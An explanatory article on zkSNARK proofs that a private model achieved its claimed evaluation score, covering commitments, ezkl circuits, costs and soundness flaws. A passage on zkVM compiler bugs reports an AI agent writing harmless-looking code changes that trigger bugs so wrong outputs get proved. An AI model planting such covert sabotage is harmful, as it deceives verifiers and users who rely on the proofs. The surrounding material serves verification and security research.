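# Zero-knowledge proofs that a private model achieved its claimed evaluation results

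## What has to be proved, and the cryptography it needs

A zero-knowledge proof of an evaluation result lets the developer of a machine-learning model prove that the model earned a stated score on a stated test without revealing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers set by training, often billions of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model, change it or resell it, so many companies keep their weights private and sell the model's answers through an online interface. Tobin South, Alexander Camuto, Shrey Jain and colleagues published the general method in February 2024 in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The provider holds the private model, makes the claim and produces the proof. The verifier is anyone who checks the proof, such as a customer, an auditor or a regulator.

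### An invented score and a swapped model

Suppose a provider announces that its model answers 92% of a benchmark correctly. Most people take the figure on trust because it is hard to check. A customer who doubts it can send the questions through the interface and count the right answers, but that costs money and shows only how some model behind the interface answered that day. The provider could release the weights so that anyone could rerun the test, but its business depends on keeping them secret.

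South and colleagues describe two ways of abusing that trust. One is to make up the score. For example, a provider could claim perfect accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for a model that doesn't exist. This works only for closed models, since anyone can download an open one and repeat the test.

The other is to swap the model after the test, which the paper considers more dangerous. The score is genuine, but the provider serves customers a different model, such as a smaller one that costs less to run, and the two are similar enough that customers are unlikely to notice. The paper also describes a hypothetical Volkswagen scenario, named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. A vendor trains a model further to make it safer and less biased, which reduces its performance. The vendor publishes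 the new version's good safety results but serves customers the earlier version because it performs better.

Bad answers need not come from fraud. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) adds the cases of a lazy provider that returns random predictions and an honest one with a bug in its serving code. A proof deals with these cases in the same way because it concerns only the computation, regardless of the provider's motives.

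To rule out an invented score, the provider has to prove that it has weights that reach that score. That proof doesn't rule out a swap, so the verifier also needs a fixed reference to the tested weights and, later, a fresh proof that a particular answer came from weights matching the reference. Providers of open models can swap weights too, but those weights don't need to be hidden, so a plain record of the computation would be enough, with less overhead.

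### Commitments and proofs

An example with playing cards illustrates both tools. A player draws one card from a standard deck and lays it face down. Nobody else can read it, and she can no longer swap it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It must be hiding (outsiders learn nothing about the committed value) and binding (the person who made it cannot later pass off a different value as the committed one).

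The player now says that her card is red. Turning it over would prove the point and give away the card. Instead she goes through the remaining 51 cards and lays all 26 black ones face up. Her own card must then be red, and the onlookers still have no idea which of the 26 red cards it is. This is a zero-knowledge proof, and it has the three properties that ZKProof (2022), a community initiative that writes reference material on the subject, requires of any such system:

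- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts. A player with a red card can always find 26 black ones in the rest of the deck.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover cannot get the verifier to accept it. A player who holds a black card can find only 25.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the secret.

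The card game's soundness is absolute if the deck is standard, but a cryptographic proof leaves a cheating prover a negligible chance of success and relies on assumptions about which mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

For a model, the equivalent of the face-down card is the weight commitment H(W), a short published value that ties the provider to one set of weights W. The provider usually makes it with a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. The provider must compute the hash inside the proof, as Kang and colleagues do. Otherwise, it could publish the hash of one model and prove things about another.

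*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for a commitment with an insurance company that uses a private model to approve or deny claims. An auditor establishes that the model is accurate. Months later, a customer whose claim the company denied wants to know whether the audited model made the decision. The commitment links the audit to the decision, because the company must prove the decision against the same published value used in the audit.

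Their formal definition of a commitment also mixes a random number into the value before condensing it. A bare hash omits the random number and so hides slightly less. Someone who suspects that a "private" model is a copy of a well-known open one can hash the open weights and compare the two hashes. This hardly matters for weights that nobody else has.

Hashing makes it worthless to prove only that suitable weights exist. There are vastly more possible weight files than short strings, so a great many files share any given string, and for almost any H(W) at least one of those files would probably score 100% on the test, even though nobody could find it. ZKProof discusses the same problem for hashes in general. The provider therefore needs a proof of knowledge, which convinces the verifier that the provider has the weights. Because the commitment is binding, the provider cannot have found a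 second, better-scoring file with the same H(W).

### What a zkSNARK adds

A proof like the card game would convince only the people in the room. A film of it would not convince anyone else, since the player might have rigged the deck beforehand. A provider that wants to publish a score needs a proof that it can produce once and that strangers can check for years afterwards. South and colleagues use a zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge).

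"Non-interactive" means that the proof is a single message from prover to verifier. In many proof systems, the verifier has to ask the prover random questions. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic avoids this exchange by having the prover derive each question from a hash of what it has already sent, so it cannot pick questions that suit it. "Succinct" means that the proof grows much more slowly than the computation it proves. Kang and colleagues' proofs for image classifiers were about 6 to 8 kilobytes. "Argument" means a proof that is sound only against provers with limited computing power, which likely includes every prover in practice.

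Kang and colleagues explain why two other cryptographic tools for computing on secret data don't fit. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but doesn't prove that the computer did the right work. Secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among several parties who keep their inputs from one another. All the parties have to be online at the same time, and protecting against those who break the rules takes a lot of communication and computing. In one case the paper cites, this took up to 550 gigabytes of communication and 657 seconds of computing per example, on toy datasets.

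### The claim in symbols

Let f be the architecture of the model, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect, and let f(x, W) be its output for an input x when the weights are W. The test set is a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its correct label. A scoring rule M turns the model's outputs and the labels into one number. For accuracy, M is the share of inputs for which the output equals the label:

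$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i, W) = y_i\big].$$

The provider publishes a triple (Π, h, s), in which Π is the combined proof, h is the weight commitment and s is the aggregate score. The statement that Π proves is that the provider knows weights W satisfying both of these conditions:

$$H(W) = h \qquad\text{and}\qquad M\big(f(x_1,W),\dots,f(x_n,W);\; y_1,\dots,y_n\big) = s.$$

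For instance, with n = 1,000 and s = 0.92, the provider claims to know weights that match h and give exactly 920 correct answers. If the provider invented the score, the weights don't give that many correct answers. If it swapped the model, the new weights don't match h, which is exposed when somebody demands a proof for one of the model's answers. The published package is an evaluation attestation, and it relies on inference proofs, each showing that the committed weights produce a given output from a given input.

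M can measure something other than accuracy. Of the nine certification schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, four certify accuracy, four certify some form of fairness, and one certifies differential privacy, a guaranteed limit on how much a model can reveal about any individual's training data. South and colleagues likewise intend their method to check fairness and bias as well as task performance. In each case, the statement applies only to the listed test set.

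The inputs, the labels, the general architecture, h and s are public. The weights and the model's intermediate values are private. The provider can make the outputs public or private. If it publishes them, a verifier can compute the score with a few lines of code, but competitors can also train an imitation on them, since zero knowledge protects only what is kept private. If it hides them, the score calculation must also be proved.

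The test set is public so that outsiders can interpret the score. A provider could hide it along with the model and publish only the test set's hash, but outsiders would then learn nothing from a score of 92% unless they could compare it with something, such as another model's score on the same hidden test.

Making the architecture public, by contrast, is a drawback for a company that regards its design as a trade secret. A proof has to follow the model's computation step by step, and a verifier who knows those steps also knows the design. In *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that schemes of this kind for convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition, reveal the number and order of the layers and the sizes of their filters. They propose a way to conceal the architecture too.

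*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers large language models, keeps nearly the same form of claim. The architecture, the test sequences, the weight commitment and the claimed value are public, and the weights and intermediate values are secret. Soundness in this setting means that a developer cannot substitute uncommitted weights, change the declared architecture or scoring objective, or claim a value that the committed weights do not reach.

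### Where the method came from

Proofs of accuracy predate the 2024 paper. In 2020 Yupeng Zhang of Texas A&M University and colleagues published one for decision trees, simple models that predict by following a series of branching questions. Zhang said in Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop new protocols to validate integrity of machine learning models* (2021) that general-purpose proof techniques would have needed days or months for common models. The tailored version took under 300 seconds.

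Later work extended these proofs to neural networks. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) proved single predictions of VGG16, a convolutional network with 15 million parameters, in 88.3 seconds each. It also proved the same network's accuracy on 20 images. This is an accuracy proof for a secret model on public data, though with 20 images the score can change only in steps of five percentage points. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) addressed the case where the test data are also secret and belong to several independent testers. It combined zkSNARKs with homomorphic encryption and split the model's computation between parties.

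Kang and colleagues then produced the first zkSNARK for a network that classifies full-resolution ImageNet photographs, and used it to design an accuracy check for customers considering buying a model or its predictions. The provider commits to an architecture and weights, and the customer commits to a test set by publishing its hash. The customer hands over the test set only after both have made these commitments and put money in escrow. The provider then returns the model's outputs with a proof for each. The customer pays for the proofs if the model reaches the agreed accuracy; otherwise, the provider forfeits its deposit. Kang and colleagues estimated the cost of this check from the cost of individual proofs.

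South and colleagues say that earlier works mention accuracy claims as an application without explaining the threats, how to combine proofs, or the system for running a benchmark. This is somewhat unfair to Kang and colleagues, who give a security model and a step-by-step protocol. However, their protocol is for a transaction between two parties with money at stake, while an evaluation attestation is a document that the provider can post anywhere and anyone can check.

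South and colleagues also claim the first practical implementation for arbitrary models, and the claim looks fair as far as generality goes. They used one set of tools to make proofs for eight kinds of model, from a linear regression to a small GPT-type language model. Their largest example had about 1.1 million parameters, a fraction of what *zkCNN* had handled three years earlier with methods built for one family of networks. The computation needed for proving kept them well short of commercial language models. By November 2025 the field had moved on to such models, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, whose answers come with zkSNARKs.

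Researchers at MIT and Microsoft wrote the 2024 paper with others including Camuto and Jason Morton, members of the team that builds ezkl. The paper's system depends on ezkl, an open-source toolkit that turns a trained model into a form a zkSNARK can handle. Camuto and Morton were therefore testing their own software, though anyone can download it and repeat the work. A version of the paper appeared later in 2024 at a workshop on algorithmic fairness at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

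## Producing the proof, from a trained model to a published score

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. Suppose a provider has trained a small neural network on it. The network takes an image and returns ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. The provider wants to publish the network's accuracy on the test images with a proof, using ezkl, the toolkit behind *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. EZKL's *Getting Started* sets out the order of the steps, which come to eight commands once the provider has exported the network:

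```
ezkl gen-settings
ezkl calibrate-settings --target accuracy
ezkl compile-circuit
ezkl get-srs
ezkl setup
ezkl gen-witness     (once per test image)
ezkl prove           (once per test image)
ezkl verify          (the verifier runs this)
```

### Exporting the network and choosing what to hide

The provider first saves the network in ONNX, an open format that stores the weights and a list of the network's operations. PyTorch and TensorFlow models both convert to it. Models such as random forests need an extra tool that rewrites them as tensor operations.

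The export fixes the size of the input, so the provider must first decide how many images each proof will cover. South and colleagues note that handling several at once can save a little time but makes each proof more demanding. One image per proof needs less memory and lets the provider spread the work over many machines. The provider also decides where the exported network ends. If it outputs all ten scores, imitators get far more to train on than if it picks the highest score and outputs only the corresponding digit.

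Next comes the settings file, which determines what the proofs will reveal. The defaults are wrong for an evaluation. According to EZKL's *Visibility*, they are private inputs, public outputs and private weights, and "private" means that the prover can choose the values freely. A provider could then use different weights for every image, or feed in images that aren't in the test set. For an evaluation, the inputs should be public and the weights should have one of these settings:

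- Hashed: every proof file contains the hash of the weights. Someone who doesn't know the weights can run the setup, but proving costs more.
- Fixed: the setup builds the weights into the circuit, which makes proving cheaper. The verification key then acts as the commitment. However, anyone with the proving key can extract the weights from it, so the provider must run the setup itself and keep that key secret. Each new version of the model also needs a new verification key.
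- KZG commitment: every proof file contains a commitment to the weights of the kind that the proof system already uses for its own data.

The setup is easiest for an outsider to check when the weights are hashed. An auditor can then rebuild the circuit from the public architecture and the settings file, and check that the verification key belongs to it. If the weights are fixed instead, the auditor would also need the weights to rebuild the circuit.

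### Rounding the weights and checking the score again

A circuit works with whole numbers, so a network's decimal weights must be quantized, or rounded to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is 1/128, a weight of 0.73 is 93.44 steps, which rounds to 93. The circuit stores only the integer 93, which represents 93/128, or about 0.727.

Multiplication requires rounding again. Multiplying 93 by 93 gives 8,649 in units of 1/16,384, so the circuit divides by 128 and rounds to return to units of 1/128. The result is 68/128, or about 0.531, whereas 0.73 squared is about 0.533. These errors accumulate from layer to layer.

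A finer grid reduces the errors but needs larger numbers, so the circuit takes more resources to prove. The calibration command searches for a compromise, and the provider sets whether it favours accuracy or low resource use. South and colleagues chose low resource use for their large models. Accuracy is the better choice for a small digit classifier because its proofs need few resources anyway.

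Rounding can change a network's answer as well as its scores. Suppose the network gives an image 0.414 for "4" and 0.411 for "9". Both round to 53/128, so the two digits tie. South and colleagues report that quantized outputs can differ from the originals by a few percent.

The proof covers the rounded network, so the provider has to recompute the accuracy from the rounded outputs before proving it. If the original network classified 9,790 of the 10,000 images correctly and the rounded one classifies 9,765, the provider can prove 97.65% but not 97.9%. This check takes little compute. The provider runs the test set in the ordinary way, then has EZKL use the input data and the compiled circuit to write a witness for each image, meaning the values that go into the circuit for that run. If rounding has reduced the accuracy too much, the provider can recalibrate and try again, but trying many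 settings and keeping the one with the best test score would be a mild form of tuning the model to the test.

### Turning a network into four kinds of check

The compiler translates every operation in the ONNX file into constraints. The resulting circuit checks that a table of numbers filled in by the provider matches what the network would have produced, without running the network itself. South and colleagues reduce all the operations to combinations of four checks.

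The most important is the running dot product, since most of a network's work consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Take inputs (2, 1) and weights (3, 4). The provider fills in a column of running totals:

$$m_0 = 0,\qquad m_1 = 0 + 2\cdot 3 = 6,\qquad m_2 = 6 + 1\cdot 4 = 10.$$

The constraint is the same at each step:

$$m_i = m_{i-1} + x_i\,y_i.$$

The last total, 10, is the dot product. If the provider writes 11 instead, the second step fails because 6 + 4 is not 11. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a neuron that takes the whole image as input needs 784 of these steps. ezkl first rewrites most operations, including matrix products, in a common notation for sums of products (Einstein summation), so it can handle them with a small set of constraints.

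The running sum or product works the same way on a single list of numbers. A sum starts from 0 and a product from 1. (The paper gives 0 for both, which must be a mistake, since every product would then be zero.) The elementwise check covers operations that add, subtract or multiply two lists entry by entry, such as adding a constant to each neuron's total.

The fourth check, table lookup, is for functions that are awkward to express as sums and products. ReLU, a very common one, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The circuit includes a table of all the permitted pairs of input and output:

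| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The proof then shows that each pair the provider used is in the table. A provider that claims an output of 1 for an input of −1 fails because the table has no such pair. Smoother functions work the same way with different tables. A real table has to cover every value that can occur, which is one reason a finer grid requires more computation.

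The circuit combines several of these checks to verify the highest score. Suppose the scores are 3, 7 and 5, and the provider claims that the maximum is 7. The circuit subtracts 6, one less than the claimed maximum, from each score, which gives −3, 1 and −1. It then applies ReLU, which gives 0, 1 and 0, and requires every result to be 0 or 1 and at least one to be 1. A claim of 5 would give 0, 3 and 1, and the 3 breaks the first rule. A claim of 9 would give three zeros, which breaks the second.

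These rules determine the maximum value, but two digits can tie for it, as "4" and "9" do above. A dishonest provider could then pick whichever digit matches the label. A copy of ezkl's release notes at Safety CLI lists a fix that makes the prover's choice deterministic in such ties.

### Making the keys and the proofs

The setup command uses the compiled circuit and a public file of cryptographic parameters to produce a large proving key and a small verification key. The provider then runs the prove command on each witness. The digit classifier needs 10,000 runs, which account for nearly all the computing. Because the witnesses already exist, the provider can do the runs in parallel.

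Each proof file contains the public values (here the image, the output and the hash of the weights) and the cryptographic proof itself. EZKL compares the two parts to a message hash and the signature on it. The verifier checks the file with the verification key and doesn't need the neural network.

### Three ways to package the results

Ten thousand proofs are not yet a score, and South and colleagues describe three ways to turn them into an evaluation attestation.

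| Package | What it discloses | Extra cost | Scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bundle of proofs | Every output | Almost none | The verifier's own |
| Generic aggregation circuit | Every output | A large additional circuit | The verifier's own |
| Custom aggregation circuit | Only the score | A large additional circuit, written for this test | The provider's, inside the circuit |

The plain bundle is a compressed folder with all the proofs and the verification key. The verifier checks the proofs and counts how many outputs match the labels. It also has to check that the proofs all contain the same weight hash and that they cover each of the 10,000 images exactly once, since the provider could otherwise leave out images that the network got wrong. The paper gives the size of the whole package for MNIST as less than 100 megabytes, although 10,000 proofs at its figure of 21 kilobytes each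 would total about 210 megabytes before compression.

An open bundle lets outsiders calculate more than the provider intended. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. Anyone with the individual outputs can calculate the accuracy for each group. The outputs can also help others imitate the model.

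A generic aggregation circuit checks all the proofs and combines them into one. The combined proof discloses just as much as the separate proofs, and producing it takes a lot of extra computing. Aggregation makes sense when posting results to a blockchain, but South and colleagues see less reason to use it for a published score, since the individual proofs are small and quick to check.

A custom circuit goes further and computes the score inside the proof. For MNIST, it checks each inference proof, confirms that the weight hash stays the same, compares each hidden output with the public label and reveals only the accuracy. It could also reveal a confusion matrix, which shows how often the network mistakes each digit for each other digit. The verifier has to trust the scoring code or read it. If the code didn't compare weight hashes, for instance, the provider could pick the best of several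 models for each image. Each new type of output or score also needs new code.

For the digit classifier, the plain bundle seems the best choice. A competitor who knows the network is 97.65% accurate can already guess nearly all its answers from the labels, so hiding single digits achieves little. Hiding outputs matters more when they are long texts that a competitor could train on.

### Scoring code that a model has written

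A multiple-choice test for a language model is not much harder to package than MNIST if each answer is a single token, the word or part of a word that the model produces in one step. HumanEval is harder because the model must write a Python function for each of 164 programming problems, and the score depends on whether each function passes a set of tests.

The first difficulty is that each token needs its own inference proof, so a function of 100 tokens needs 100. The provider can produce these proofs in parallel if it first generates the whole function as usual, saving a witness for every step, and proves the steps afterwards. South and colleagues did this with nanoGPT, a small language model, on a sample of HumanEval.

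In a plain bundle, the verifier can see the generated code. It checks that each step's input contains the tokens from earlier steps, assembles the function and runs the tests on its own computer. It should also check the rule for choosing each token from the model's scores. If the rule involves chance, a provider could generate many functions and publish only the one that passed.

If the provider wants to keep the generated code secret, the proof must show that the inference proofs are valid and in the right order, and that the code ran correctly and passed the tests. Proving that the code ran correctly is a different kind of problem from proving a neural network's inference, because the network performs the same operations on every input and needs only one circuit, while every generated function is a new program.

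A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) can do this. Its circuit represents a simple processor, so it can prove the execution of any program compiled for that processor. For HumanEval, the program would be a Python interpreter that runs the generated function and its tests. However, the proof covers the compiled program, not the source code that people read. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) collected 88 known compiler bugs and tested them on two zkVMs. On one of them, SP1, 48 bugs led to a wrong output, which SP1 would prove just as it would a correct one.

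Existing programs rarely trigger these bugs by accident. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 programs from popular SP1 projects with both buggy and corrected compilers, and the outputs matched on every input they tried. But the bugs were easy to trigger deliberately. For about $40 per project, an AI agent wrote harmless-looking changes that triggered a known bug in 11 of 20 projects. Four of those 11 then produced wrong output, including an image editor that would produce a proof that an untouched photograph was the darkened version.

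A provider that writes its own scoring program has a motive to do something similar. The verifier should therefore compile the program itself, using a compiler without known bugs, and accept only proofs about that compiled version.

### Faults that a valid proof can hide

A proof can pass every check and still be worthless. One weak point is the structured reference string, a public file that the setup needs. Creating it involves a secret number, and the file contains powers of that number, encoded so that people can use them to make and check proofs but can't recover the secret. Anyone who knows the secret can forge a proof of any score. South and colleagues call the leftover secret "toxic waste" and warn that it also threatens privacy.

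ezkl uses a file from the Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony, in which many people build up the secret together. Each participant multiplies a random number of their own into the encoded secret, passes the file on and destroys the number. If three participants used 3, 5 and 7, the final secret would be 105, and two of them could not work it out without the third. (The real numbers are far too large to guess.) The file is safe as long as at least one participant really destroyed their number. A verifier should download the ceremony's file independently, since a provider that made its own file would know the secret.

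Errors in the circuit compiler are harder to rule out. Suppose the compiler omitted the constraint on the second step of the dot product above. An honest provider would still write 10, but a dishonest one could write 100 and get a valid proof. Cryptographers call such a circuit underconstrained. Ordinary tests don't reveal the fault because they use correctly computed values.

Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested circuit toolchains with dishonest values. Their program runs the same computation on two inputs that give different outputs, then combines the input of one run with the output of the other. A correct circuit must reject this mismatched pair. They found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness, across all four toolchains they tested. One bug, in the Noir toolchain, earned a $70,000 bounty.

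They did not test ezkl, but an auditor could try the same method on the digit classifier by taking the witness for a "4" and inserting the output for a "9". EZKL's *Security* acknowledges the risk of underconstrained circuits, and argues that compiled circuits should eventually be less prone to this problem than handwritten ones. The proof system can also be faulty. According to Tan and colleagues, a payment protocol called Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026 because of a bug in the proof system it relied on, even though its circuit was correct.

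The third weak point is the preprocessing before the circuit starts. An MNIST file stores each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and the provider rescales and quantizes these numbers before they enter the circuit. The proof covers only the resulting numbers. The verifier therefore has to repeat the conversion from the original images and compare the results with the public inputs in the proofs. Otherwise, the provider could alter difficult digits to make them easier to classify.

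For language models, the step outside the proof is tokenization, which turns text into numbered tokens. South and colleagues assume that the tokenizer is public and start their proofs from the tokens. If the tokenizer were private, a verifier could not tell whether the numbers stood for the test question or for the question with the answer attached.

### The audit of ezkl

Zkonduit's *EZKL*, the toolkit's official code page, says that the security firm Trail of Bits audited version 21.0.0. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) dates the review to March 2025 and lists the effort as 11 weeks, but does not list any findings. The experiments in the 2024 paper came before the audit, so they used an unaudited version.

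The documentation's *Security* page still states that ezkl has not been audited. The page has no date and doesn't specify a version. The statement is wrong for version 21.0.0 and probably predates the audit. It may well be true of later releases, since an audit covers only the code the auditors examined.

It is also unclear how serious any problems were. The release notes that mention the fix for ties also list new range checks on a model's inputs and outputs, but don't link either change to the audit. Halo2, the proof system that ezkl builds on, allows people to make serious mistakes in the circuits they write with it. Trail of Bits' *A deep dive into Axiom's Halo2 circuits* (2025) describes several soundness and underconstrained bugs in another company's Halo2 circuits. A provider should therefore publish the ezkl version along with the score, and a verifier should ask to see the audit's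 findings and check how the code has changed since version 21.0.0.

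## Estimating the cost, from small classifiers to large language models

Every run of the prove command uses the same circuit and takes about the same time whatever the input, so the provider can estimate the total cost of an evaluation attestation in advance. The method in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* comes to five steps:

1. Count the constraints in the circuit. The number follows from the operations in the model, and counting them takes very little computing.
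2. Round the count up to the next power of two, because the proof system works only with circuits of those sizes.
3. Find the time per proof for a circuit of that size, from published measurements or a trial run.
4. Multiply by the number of test items. If the model writes text, multiply by the number of tokens it writes, since each token needs its own proof.
5. Check that the machine has enough memory to hold the proving key.

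For N proofs of a circuit with n constraints, the total time is

$$T = N \cdot t\big(2^{\lceil \log_2 n\rceil}\big),$$

where t(r) is the time for one proof of a circuit of size r. Multiplying T by the hourly price of a suitable machine gives the cost in money. Combining the proofs into one costs extra.

Rounding the number of constraints up to a power of two can nearly double the prover's work. A circuit with 1,000,000 constraints rounds up to 1,048,576, an increase of about 5%, while one with 1,100,000 rounds up to 2,097,152, an increase of about 91%.

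### The measurements from 2024

South and colleagues timed one proof for each of eight models without a graphics processor (GPU). They started on a 10-core Intel Xeon machine with 1 terabyte of memory, which they chose because the proving keys are so large. They ran the final experiments on similar machines in ezkl's cloud, which were about 20% faster.

| Model | Parameters | Constraints | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | Proving key |
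|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 62 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 626 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 23 KB | 16 MB |
| Perceptron | 3,600 | 1,920 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Random forest | 80 | 3,627 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
| Small CNN | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
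| VAE decoder | 1,065,000 | 2,016,600 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 9,398,900 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

The perceptron is a simple digit classifier like the one in the MNIST example, and the CNN is a convolutional network that also classifies digits. The LSTM is an older type of language model. The VAE decoder generates pictures of faces.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of proving time. nanoGPT has a quarter of the VAE decoder's parameters but takes almost 20 times as long to prove, because the circuit has to check every use of a weight and some architectures use each weight many times. The smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 model that nanoGPT imitates, has about 500 times as many parameters as this nanoGPT.

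The verifier can check every proof in under three seconds, and no verification key is larger than 4.2 kilobytes.

### Ten thousand digits and 164 programs

Proving the perceptron's results on the 10,000 MNIST test images takes 10,000 × 0.3 seconds, or 50 minutes. Proving the CNN's takes about 8.6 hours. A verifier can check either set of proofs in about five minutes or less. Compression probably wouldn't bring the perceptron's 210 megabytes of proofs below the paper's figure of 100 megabytes unless the files store the proofs as text, because proof data looks random and so hardly compresses.

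HumanEval's 164 problems take far longer. At an assumed 100 tokens per program, nanoGPT needs 16,400 proofs:

$$16{,}400 \times 2{,}781\ \text{s} \approx 45.6\ \text{million seconds} \approx 528\ \text{days}.$$

A hundred machines in parallel would finish in a little over five days, and each would need room for the 219-gigabyte key. At an assumed $5 an hour per machine, the total cost would be about $63,000, even though the model is far too small to write useful programs. The proofs would take up 11.5 gigabytes and about 12 hours to check.

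### How fast the cost grows

South and colleagues describe the growth in proving time as linear in the main text but sublinear in an appendix. Their measurements support each description over part of the range, but neither description fits at the top of the range. The table below compares successive neural networks, with the number of constraints rounded up to a power of two as in step 2.

| Step up | Rounded constraints | Proving time | Proving key |
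|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron to CNN | × 32 | × 10 | × 28 |
| CNN to LSTM | × 8 | × 11 | × 11 |
| LSTM to VAE decoder | × 4 | × 4.1 | × 3.9 |
| VAE decoder to nanoGPT | × 8 | × 19.6 | × 13.7 |

For the smallest circuits, time grows more slowly than size, probably because every proof has a fixed overhead. From the LSTM to the VAE decoder, the growth is almost exactly linear. nanoGPT has 4.7 times as many constraints as the VAE decoder, or 8 times as many after rounding, but takes 19.6 times as long.

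Estimating a large model's proving time from a smaller model's can give a figure that is far too low. Multiplying the VAE decoder's 142 seconds by 8 predicts 19 minutes for a nanoGPT proof, but the actual time is 46 minutes. The proving key grows by a factor of 13.7, so nanoGPT's circuit probably holds more data per row than the VAE decoder's. Scaling by key size predicts 32 minutes, which is still too low but much closer.

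The constraint count is also misleading for the random forest, which has about twice as many constraints as the perceptron but takes ten times as long and needs a key 20 times the size. The lookup tables are a likely reason, since a circuit must have room for its largest table even if it has few constraints. A provider should therefore run the setup, check the key size and time one real proof before committing to thousands.

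South and colleagues also suggest splitting a large model into pieces, such as one per attention block, and proving each piece separately. They argue that this should reduce the total work because work grows sublinearly with circuit size, but sublinear growth implies the opposite. If doubling a circuit less than doubles the work, proving two halves takes more work than proving the whole. Splitting saves work where growth is faster than linear, as it seems to be around nanoGPT's size.

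Splitting the computation into pieces can also reduce the waste from rounding. nanoGPT's 9.4 million constraints round up to 16.8 million, whereas five equal pieces would round up to 10.5 million in total. Each piece would also need a much smaller key. But the provider would have to prove that the output of each piece is the input of the next.

### Provers built for language models

These figures are out of date. Later systems gave up some of ezkl's generality for methods that suit large neural networks, and several moved the proving to GPUs. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved an inference of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. *zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) proved a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds on a CPU. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) took about 20 minutes for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on 64 CPU threads.

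Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, also aim to cover complete language models. The proof covers every layer, from the numbers that represent the input tokens to the choice of the next token. The project's code page lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models, with benchmarks on a single machine. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters.

### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to check that a response came from the model a developer names. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, 1.6 million times as many as the 2024 nanoGPT.

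The provider first commits to the weights. This step takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. For each request, the prover records the model's calculations and proves that they follow from the committed weights. One Nvidia H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores processes about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about 17 seconds without a GPU.

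Several design choices account for the speed. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 specialised blocks called experts, and a router picks one of them to work alongside a shared one. 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so the work depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters in use rather than all 400 billion. The proof also shows that the router picked the right expert, without revealing which one.

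Memory limited the size of model that ezkl could handle. FlashProve keeps about 232 gigabytes of weights in main memory and loads them onto the GPU a section at a time, so one 80-gigabyte GPU is enough. The machine needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory in total.

Handling requests in batches of 24 raises the prover's speed from about 17 to 110 tokens a second. A single request takes about 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 takes only 223 seconds because the requests share part of the work of checking the weight commitment. Larger batches add little speed. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, a size that is unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards according to Anthropic's performance guide.

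FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions. Such proofs generally don't need a structured reference string or the ceremony that creates it, but they tend to be much larger. This helps explain why a FlashProve proof is 19 megabytes, while a nanoGPT proof is 0.7.

### What the headline speed counts

The rate of 110 tokens a second includes prompt tokens. In the main test, each proof covered a window of 1,024 tokens but checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-token answer.

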